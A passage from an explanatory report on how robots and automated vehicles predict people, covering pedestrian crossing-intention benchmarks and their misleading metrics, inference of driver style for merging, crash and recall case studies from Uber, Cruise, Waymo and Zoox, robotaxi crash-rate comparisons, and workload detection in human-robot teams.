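Both kinds of model can predict poorly in unfamiliar scenes. Forecasters can carry over patterns from the places where they were trained, as the networks did at the hotel. A rational-agent model's general assumptions, such as that people avoid collisions, are more likely to hold in a new place, but a list of goals written for one kitchen may not fit another. A forecaster that also tracks how well its predictions match people's behavior, like the one Nakamura and Bansal adapted for drivers, can at least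 make more cautious predictions in a new scene.

When a robot's success depends on how someone responds to it, whether the data includes that response matters more than how much data there is. A designer without such recordings has a better chance with a rational-agent model, which can predict a reaction nobody has recorded. The evidence for this comes from the simulated merge. A test with real drivers would be hard to run, because measuring how often each model is wrong would require letting robots fail around people.

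## How do automated vehicles judge whether a pedestrian will cross or a driver will give way?

A trajectory forecaster outputs several likely paths for everyone near a car, but a car approaching a person at the kerb mainly has to decide whether to brake. Many researchers therefore train a separate program to predict whether the pedestrian will step into the road. The car also has to judge whether other drivers will make room. That depends on their driving style, which the car can infer only from how they drive.

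### One or two seconds ahead

In the standard test, a program is given 16 video frames of a pedestrian, or about half a second, and predicts whether they will start to cross one to two seconds later. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 to 28 metres in that time. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop, so it can stop in time with two seconds' warning but may not with one.

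A pedestrian's position and speed show whether they are heading for the kerb, and their posture can show that they are about to set off. Head direction is harder to interpret, because someone looking at the car may be checking that they can go or waiting for it to pass. Traffic lights and marked crossings change how likely people are to cross. Most programs also use the car's own speed.

*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a program that combines many of these cues. It first forecasts the pedestrian's position and the car's speed for the next two seconds. It then draws the observed and predicted positions as rectangles on the camera images and passes the images to a neural network. Another network receives the distance and angle from the pedestrian to the road, the pavement, the two largest vehicles and two other pedestrians. The program's last layers combine the results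 into a yes-or-no prediction of whether the pedestrian will cross. This takes about 0.2 seconds on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to detect and track the pedestrian.

### Wanting to cross and crossing

Most of this work uses two datasets of video filmed from cars. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from North America and Europe, and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has six hours of footage, all from Toronto in clear weather. In both, annotators marked each pedestrian's position and behaviour and whether they crossed. JAAD comes in two versions. *TrajFusionNet* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Landry and Akhloufi's program, reports that the smaller version mostly shows people who are crossing or about to cross, and that the full one adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing.

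*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE also has separate labels for wanting to cross and for crossing. Because a camera can't record what someone wants, people watched the videos and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. A person waiting for a gap in traffic has the goal of reaching the far side of the road, but at that moment intends to stand still.

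The standard test for "crossing intention prediction" scores whether the person crossed. Someone who wanted to cross but waited because the car didn't slow down therefore gets the same label as someone waiting for a bus.

### Why accuracy misleads

In most of the data, far fewer pedestrians cross than do not. The table gives the counts from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). Its other columns show what a program would score if it ignored the video and always gave the same answer.

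| Dataset | People who cross | Accuracy of always "no" | F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, smaller version | 402 of 648 | 38% | 0.77 |
| JAAD, full version | 490 of 2,580 | 81% | 0.32 |
| PIE | 512 of 1,842 | 72% | 0.44 |

F1 combines two measures that ignore the easy "no" answers. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the program predicts:

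F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PedFormer, a program from 2023, had the highest accuracy on the full version of JAAD in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, at 93 per cent. But its recall was 0.46, so it missed more than half of the people who crossed. F1 can also be misleadingly high when most people cross. *ACIT* (2025) reports a leading F1 of 0.79 on the smaller version of JAAD, but always answering "yes" would score almost as high if the test clips have the same proportion of people who cross as the whole set.

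A program with a good F1 score on a dataset may score lower on a street where crossings are rarer. On the full version of JAAD, Landry and Akhloufi's program has a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.82 and an accuracy of 89 per cent, which implies that it wrongly flags about one in ten of the people who don't cross. If only two in every 100 pedestrians in view were about to cross, about 85 per cent of its warnings would be false.

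### Recent scores and unfamiliar streets

Landry and Akhloufi's program reached an F1 of 0.87 on PIE and 0.73 on the full version of JAAD, each 0.01 better than its predecessor. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.78 on the full version of JAAD, which give an F1 of 0.76. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.84 on the same data. That program's F1 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.027, so a gain of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

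These programs were trained and tested on the same dataset. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven models on one dataset and tested them on another, leaving out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't record it as a number. All the models did worse when moved between PIE and JAAD, some did worse than random guessing based on how common crossing was, and their ranking changed. General video models first trained on a million sports clips did about as well as models designed for pedestrians.

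Landry and Akhloufi instead trained their program on both datasets together, also without the car's speed. They had separately measured the effect of removing speed, so readers can tell how much of the drop came from mixing the data.

| Training data | Uses the car's speed | F1 on PIE | F1 on JAAD, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | Yes | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Same dataset as the test | No | 0.81 | 0.71 |
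| Both datasets | No | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Losing the speed data explains more than half of the drop on PIE but only a quarter of the drop on JAAD. One older program failed with the mixed training. On JAAD it predicted that every pedestrian would cross, which gave it perfect recall but only 20 per cent accuracy.

A planner also needs predictions with reliable probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70 per cent chance of crossing, about 70 per cent cross. When Gesnouin and colleagues averaged versions of each model trained on the different datasets, two of the models had nearly the same F1 on the full version of JAAD, 0.37 and 0.35. But one model's confidence was off by 4 percentage points on average, and the other's by 19. A car that brakes when the probability of crossing passes a threshold would behave very differently with these two models.

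### Vision-language models and the dark

Vision-language models are trained on a much wider range of images than JAAD and PIE contain, so they might predict more accurately on unfamiliar streets. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) tested several by showing them 16 frames with a red box around the pedestrian and asking about the next 16. With a plain question, GPT-4V was right 54 per cent of the time on the data used to develop the prompts. Asking it to observe posture, limbs and body orientation raised this to 62 per cent, and describing how the car's speed had changed raised it to 72.

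Azarmi and colleagues conclude that models such as GPT-4V outperform conventional ones, but their results are more mixed. On PIE, GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the best specialised program. On a third dataset, of busy intersections, the two were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.69.

PIE contains no night-time footage, and JAAD has only three night-time clips. In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) collected night-time dashcam video from six cities and tested newer models on 115 two-second clips, 32 of which ended with the person starting to cross.

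| Judge | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 79% | 0.64 |
| Five people (average) | 88% | 0.80 |
| Always "no" | 72% | 0 |

Gemini did worse than a program that always answers "no", and ChatGPT did only a little better. When a lamppost briefly hid a pedestrian in poor light, all five people still correctly predicted the crossing, but Gemini did not. However, the models had to judge up to 20 clips from a single video with one prompt, which may have been harder than judging the clips separately. The clips also stopped at the moment of crossing, so even the human score doesn't show how well anyone can predict a crossing two seconds ahead in the dark.

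### Timid and aggressive drivers

For drivers, researchers often start from a simple model of normal traffic and infer its settings. The Intelligent Driver Model predicts how hard a driver will accelerate:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g\*/g)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ their desired speed, a their maximum acceleration and g the gap to the car ahead. When both cars have the same speed, the driver's desired gap, g\*, is g₀ + Tv, where g₀ is the gap they leave when stationary and T is a time gap. If the driver is closing on the car ahead, g\* is larger.

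Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, used this model with settings for timid, normal and aggressive drivers. Suppose the automated car merges 40 metres ahead of a driver when both are travelling at 27 metres a second, and the driver slows by 0.6 metres a second over the next 0.75 seconds.

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
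| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap when stationary (m) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Predicted response to the merge (m/s²) | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Probability after the driver slows | 31% | 63% | 6% |

The last row starts from equal probabilities and uses the study's allowance for random variation in speed. The driver is probably normal, and is making room. The study's program made the same calculation with hundreds of particles, each a guess at one driver's settings.

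Lane changes are also evidence of how aggressive a driver is. In the study's model, drivers change lanes if their own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor times the gain or loss to the drivers behind, exceeds a threshold. If changing lanes would increase a driver's acceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared and reduce the other drivers' acceleration by 0.7 in total, an aggressive driver with a politeness factor of 0 would change lanes, but a timid driver with a factor of 1 would not.

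Other researchers learn the hidden states from recordings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Interpretable Internal States of Merging Tasks at Highway On-Ramps*, found that three states were enough to describe how merges unfolded on a Chinese highway. These states describe the interaction between the cars rather than any one driver. But all 789 merges in the data were courteous, so we can learn little from the model about drivers who refuse to make room.

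### Planning with a belief about each driver

Sunberg and colleagues measured how much knowing other drivers' settings helps a simulated car move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. They compared a planner that treated every driver as normal with one that knew each driver's true settings. If one hard-braking event in every two trips was acceptable, the planner with perfect knowledge reached the left lane 9 seconds sooner, halving the time.

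A real car has to infer each driver's settings. When the settings were unrelated to one another, a planner that used the full probability distribution over them closed about half of this gap, while one that used only the most likely settings did little better than assuming that every driver was normal. When the settings were correlated, so that fast drivers also left short gaps and were impolite, both planners closed the gap completely. Drivers usually travel near their preferred speed, so that speed is easy to infer, but their response to a merge can be observed only when someone merges.

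Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, repeated the test, giving the car 1,000 metres to reach the left lane. They counted a trip as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or slowed below 15 metres a second. Planning with the full belief typically halved the rate of unsafe trips or raised the success rate by 50 per cent, compared with planners that ignored differences between drivers or treated them as random noise.

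The gain depended on how the planner used its belief about other drivers. Suppose a driver has an 80 per cent chance of being timid and a 20 per cent chance of being aggressive. The average is a fairly timid driver who would make room, so a planner that uses the average merges and is wrong one time in five. In the 2020 study, this kind of planner was overconfident, and hindsight optimisation, which weighs each possibility separately, did better. The most complete planner, which also accounted for what it might learn later, beat hindsight optimisation only in some cases, because the car did not need to sacrifice performance to learn about other drivers.

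The researchers also tested the planners with incorrect assumptions about the driver population. Performance fell when real drivers varied more than the planner assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. A designer who is unsure how much drivers vary is therefore better off assuming a wide range.

All drivers in both studies were simulated and followed the same formulas that the planners used to predict them. Their style never changed during a trip, and they could not crash. The results show that inferring driving style could help a lot, but the gain on a real freeway could be much smaller.

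### Pedestrians and drivers respond to the car

The car's speed is one of the most useful cues for predicting a crossing, but it may be useful for the wrong reason. In the JAAD and PIE datasets, a person was driving. If the driver slowed because someone was about to step out, the speed reflects the driver's prediction. In an automated car, the planner sets the speed. If the planner holds the speed steady because the program predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the program then uses that steady speed as further evidence that the pedestrian will wait. An assistive arm that counts its own movements as evidence of the user's goal has the same problem.

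The pedestrian is also watching the car, so the decision to cross can depend on what the car does. Suppose someone at the kerb would cross 90 per cent of the time if the car slowed and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't. A car that predicts a crossing and slows is right 90 per cent of the time, and so is a car that predicts the person will wait and keeps going. But when the second car is wrong, someone is in front of a car that hasn't braked. Prediction accuracy therefore can't show which car drives better. As when merging, the planner needs a separate forecast for each of its possible plans.

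Few recordings show crossings from the pedestrian's point of view. Most research predicts crossings using cameras on vehicles or beside the road, according to *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026), which uses the pedestrian's own view instead. That view can include things a car's camera misses, such as a van that hides the car from the pedestrian.

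Pedestrians' expectations also depend on how local drivers behave. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian that learned to cross in one traffic environment, then trained further in another with different norms about giving way. After the further training, it ran and turned back less often and walked across more smoothly. Real pedestrians might adapt similarly to cars that reliably stop for them, and a program trained on today's recordings would then underestimate how often people step out.

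## How has the prediction of road users failed in practice?

Test scores measure how often a program misjudges people in recordings, but not what happens when a car acts on a misjudgement. That information comes from crash reports and recalls, and the best of these come from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates a few serious crashes in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and a company that recalls vehicles has to file a report with it, even if the repair is a software update the company has already installed. Companies write these recall reports themselves, so the reports are better evidence of what a car did than of whose fault it was.

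An automated car can fail to detect a person, predict their movement incorrectly, or predict it correctly but plan a bad response. A human supervisor, in the car or at a remote desk, can also fail to step in. Serious crashes often involve several of these failures.

### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the SUV's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software tracked her from then on, but it never correctly predicted her path.

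The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its past positions, and from a goal based on its label. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Pedestrians got a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

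| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
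| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the software gave Herzberg a new label, it ignored her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a label long enough to build up a history, it used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the lane, parallel to the SUV. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

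Judging by the lane widths in the report, she walked about nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres a second. The constant-velocity model that worked so well on recorded pedestrians would have predicted that she would enter the SUV's lane. The SUV also had time to act on such a prediction. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts it 48 metres from the point of impact with 2.5 seconds left, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own braking limits if it had started braking at once.

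The software never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But pedestrians were not rare on that stretch of road. The city later counted 66 in 24 hours, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a path.

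Planning failed next. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for a full second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but she got no alert until it had ended. Even then, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber allowed maximum braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. The SUV hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour.

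Supervision also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings of what they did. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off during tests, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

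The NTSB expected experimental software to make mistakes like this one and put more weight on the missing safeguards. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for not managing the risk that its software could not classify a person crossing mid-block or predict their path. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there and noted that drugs might have impaired her judgement.

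After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision. It also restored the second operator and Volvo's emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019), but the company made this estimate already knowing the details of the crash.

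### A driver in the wrong lane

Uber's software assumed that people cross at crosswalks. Four years later, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, relied on a similar assumption about lanes. On 3 June 2022, it was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 64 kilometres an hour in a lane reserved for right turns and buses, where the limit was 40. The Cruise car predicted that the Prius would turn right into the same road, and braked hard mid-turn. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. The crash injured two people.

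The lane suggested a right turn, but the Prius was going too fast to make one without first braking sharply. At 64 kilometres an hour, a car would need about twice the grip of ordinary tyres to take a corner with a radius of 15 metres. A program that used the speed as well as the lane would have kept some probability on the driver going straight.

Cruise defended the decision in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), arguing that the car had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. It also cited the police report, which found the other driver most at fault. NHTSA was more direct about the defect, saying that the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little when a road user suddenly changed course, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022).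 Cruise's remedy supports NHTSA's reading, since the company stopped unprotected left turns and then released an update that improved prediction, among other things. Cruise said the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One event gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million.

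### A bendy bus and a towed truck

A motion model is an assumption about how a kind of object moves, such as that a car travels roughly in the direction it points. Two recalls came from vehicles that did not move as the model assumed.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car's sensors detected both of the bus's hinged sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed down, the software was still relying on outdated information about the front section. It assumed that this section was moving forward and would pull the rear along with it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's investigation attributed the crash to this prediction error, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which mentions no injuries.

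On 11 December 2023, a self-driving Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in the centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the Waymo car's lane. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records low relative speeds and no injuries in either collision.

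Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that the mismatch in angle between the two trucks had made the car "incorrectly" predict the pickup's motion. Neither document gives the path that the software predicted. But the mismatch persisted, so a car that compared its predictions with the pickup's movement would probably have found the same error repeatedly before it got close. Running checks on the model, such as estimating β online, are meant to catch that kind of error.

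### Who gives way?

Google's crash in February 2016 was much slower. One of its test cars in Mountain View, California, had to move back into traffic as a bus came up from behind. In a monthly report quoted by Worth, Google wrote that the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield "because we were ahead of it". The test driver also assumed that the bus would slow or stop. Google supposed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. The car was moving at about 3 kilometres an hour and the bus at 24. Nobody was hurt, but the crash damaged the car's left front fender, its front wheel and a sensor, according to IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident*.

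Google changed its software so that its cars would be less likely to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield. Inquirer's *Google self-driving car collides with bus* reports that the company accepted "some responsibility" and called the crash an example of the negotiation that is part of normal driving. The comparison with human drivers is fair, since the test driver also expected the bus to yield. The simulated merge raised the same risk, because the robot overestimated a driver's willingness to brake, though it cut in without a crash.

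On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, crashed in Las Vegas after making the opposite error. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered to the right. But the car had stopped to let it pass, Zoox told Claims Journal (2025), and the two collided. Nobody was injured.

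Zoox gave an "inaccurately confident prediction" as the cause of the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). A driver who creeps forward may be about to go or may only want a better view, but the robotaxi planned as though only one of these were possible. Zoox found in simulation that the problem arose only above 64 kilometres an hour. At lower speeds, the robotaxi presumably has enough time to correct a wrong prediction.

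Unnecessary braking can also cause a collision. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked too hard, one for a cyclist alongside and the other because the software wrongly anticipated a collision. In the chronology it filed with NHTSA, Zoox maintained that neither problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. It recalled the software in March 2025, after a ten-month inquiry and "in light of NHTSA's position". The false alarms that worried Uber are therefore a real danger, though Uber responded by delaying all emergency braking.

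### Causes and repairs

| Crash | Cause of the misprediction | Days until a software repair began | Vehicles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Assumption that the other party would yield | Not given | – |
| Uber, 2018 | Wrong label, and no category for crossing mid-block | Not given | – |
| Cruise, 2022 | No allowance for going straight on from a turning lane | 33 | 80 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Motion model that did not fit a bendy bus | 2 | 300 |
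| Waymo, 2023 | Motion model that did not fit a towed truck | 9 | 444 |
| Zoox, 2025 | Assumption that the other party would not yield | 8 | 270 |

In every case except Google's, the software had recorded some evidence against its prediction, such as Herzberg's changing position or the slowing rear of the bus. It discarded that evidence or gave it less weight than an assumption about the type of object or the rules of the road. More data of the usual kind might not have helped much, because people mostly cross at crosswalks and turn right from right-turn lanes.

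The companies could repair these faults quickly because they own the cars and can update them all at once. Each update addressed the situation that had caused the crash, but the filings include no independent test of whether the software also improved in similar situations. An update can also fail to fix the original problem. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its cars drove on while school buses still had their stop signs out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

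### Failures that were not predictions

Several well-known incidents had other causes, including most of those behind the recalls of 2026.

| Incident or defect | What failed |
|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023: another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then tried to pull over | Detection of the collision |
| Zoox, May 2025: a robotaxi began to move while a fallen scooter rider lay beside it, without touching the rider | Detection |
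| Waymo, 2025: cars moved off before a school bus had withdrawn its stop sign | Planning |
| Waymo, 2026: cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes that they had detected | Planning |
| Waymo, 2026: cars drove into construction zones on freeways | Detection, planning or both |
| Zoox, 2026: software might not detect heavy smoke | Detection |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise's filing for the 2023 crash, identifies the collision detection subsystem as the faulty part. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars in the construction zones either failed to recognise the closure or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. None of these filings blames a remote operator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers the scooter case, the Zoox car has a separate backup system that detects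 impacts and alerts a remote team, but the company still had to repair the car's own tracking.

The 2026 case closest to a misprediction was a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car-enthusiast site, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* lists what is probably the same crash, in Austin, with no injuries.

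Waymo describes this as a problem with following manual traffic control. The car had understood the officer, so the failure was mainly one of planning. But as in the Tempe crash, a brief change in what the sensors could detect caused the car to lose information that was still true, in this case that the officer had told it to wait. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November 2026 and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over this fault and a separate problem with closed freeway lanes.

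### What goes unreported

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, counting any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property as a crash. If a car wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait but brakes in time, there is no contact and nothing to report. The public record therefore can't show how often cars mispredict. It includes only some of the cases where other safeguards failed too, and it leaves out crashes that a good prediction prevented.

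Even reported crashes often have no stated cause. Three of the four recall reports on mispredicted vehicles list the cause as "not reported", so the explanation has to come from the company's narrative elsewhere in the form. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Unnecessary braking may have caused some of these, as it did with the Zoox motorcycles, but the NTSB gives no causes for them. Official findings can also take years. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica, and the federal investigations were still open in November.

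### Crash rates

The strongest independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Its July 2026 study covered about 50 million miles that the cars drove without anyone at the wheel between 2021 and 2024. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Their rate of crashes that caused injuries was 81 per cent lower. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

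Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and cover 271 million miles in five urban areas.

| Crashes that caused | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |

Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers. Waymo calculated these rates itself, although it publishes the data behind them. It raised the human rate by 32 per cent because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone incidents happened, and can't account for every difference, such as the time of day.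 Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

Some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say much of the gap may come from good sensors and automatic emergency braking, which a human driver in a new car would also have. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can be used as publicity that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

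There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This evidence doesn't cover Cruise, Zoox or Uber's test programme, and it bears only indirectly on prediction. A car that often mispredicts people but drives slowly and brakes quickly could have the same crash rate as one that predicts them well.

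## Can a robot tell when its partner is overloaded, inattentive or tired?

If the car in the Tempe crash had been able to detect that its operator was looking at her phone, it might have warned her or slowed down. But overload, inattention and fatigue need different responses. A warning tone may help a worker who has not noticed the robot, but it gives an overloaded worker one more thing to deal with and does not relieve tired shoulders.

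### Mental workload

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. When someone concentrates, the intervals between their heartbeats tend to become more regular and their pupils widen. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure changes in blood oxygen. Mistakes and delays are also evidence of workload. Researchers often label their data using the NASA-TLX questionnaire, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

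*SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) estimated a person's cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech workload separately. A single total would not show a robot how to help. For example, if an alarm sounds while someone is talking on the radio, replacing the sound with a light removes the conflict, but taking over another of their tasks does not.

The 18 participants supervised a simulated aircraft, walking between screens to track a target, watch gauges, manage fuel and answer radio calls. They wore a chest strap, a microphone and an armband on each forearm. Every five seconds, neural networks estimated each kind of workload from the previous 30 seconds of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Another network predicted performance a minute ahead.

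The system automated the tasks the person was not working on if predicted performance fell below 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, or if three estimates in a row showed overload. It handed the tasks back if predicted performance rose above 0.85 or three estimates showed too little work. The gap between the two limits helps stop tasks from switching back and forth, which would add to the workload. The system could also change how it communicated, for example by letting people answer a radio call by voice instead of walking to the screen.

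| During overload | No adaptation | Automates tasks | Changes communication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Time to respond to a radio call | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Time with fuel at the right level | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

Only eight people used any of the adaptive versions. Their overall scores are hard to compare because each averages only the tasks that were active. The fairest comparison is between no adaptation and changed communication, which had the same active tasks. Even in that comparison, the system did not recognise speech, and assumed that anyone who spoke had named the right radio and frequency. It also identified the person's current task from their last keystroke or joystick movement, whereas a robot in a workshop would probably have to infer the task from a camera.

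The same kind of five-part workload estimate has been used outside the laboratory. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots? (2023)* describes a US military field exercise in which one commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold.

Pupil size is easier to measure than five kinds of workload, but pupils respond much more to light than to mental effort. To correct for this, Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, brightened a black screen in each participant's virtual-reality headset in 18 steps. They used the results to predict the person's pupil size at any brightness, and any difference from that prediction may be due to effort. They set each person's threshold at two standard deviations above the average of the processed signal from a five-minute practice run that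 became steadily harder.

Pairs of people then worked with two simulated robots on a space station. They had to mark rock formations on a map while keeping the station's power tubes working. A person had to switch off a damaged tube before a robot could repair it. The robots normally patrolled and announced only which wing had damage. If either person's signal crossed the threshold within a 30-second window, for the next 30 seconds a robot that found a damaged tube named it, waited beside it and reminded the people to come, but stopped looking for new damage.

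Teams repaired an average of 8.54 tubes with the adaptive robots and 4.46 with the ordinary ones. But the adaptive robots spent about 80 per cent of their time in the helping mode, so it is unclear how much the workload estimate contributed. Aygun and colleagues expected robots that always helped in this way to do worse, but did not test this.

The threshold may have been easy to cross. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2.3 per cent of readings are more than two standard deviations above the average. If each second were an independent reading, one person would have a 50 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within 30 seconds with no rise in workload, and a pair would have a 75 per cent chance. Smoothing makes neighbouring readings similar, so the true chance is probably lower. The researchers also excluded three of the 24 pairs because their signals never crossed the threshold, and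 another eight because of technical faults. The experiment is therefore better evidence for naming the tube and waiting beside it than for choosing the moment by pupil size.

### Attention

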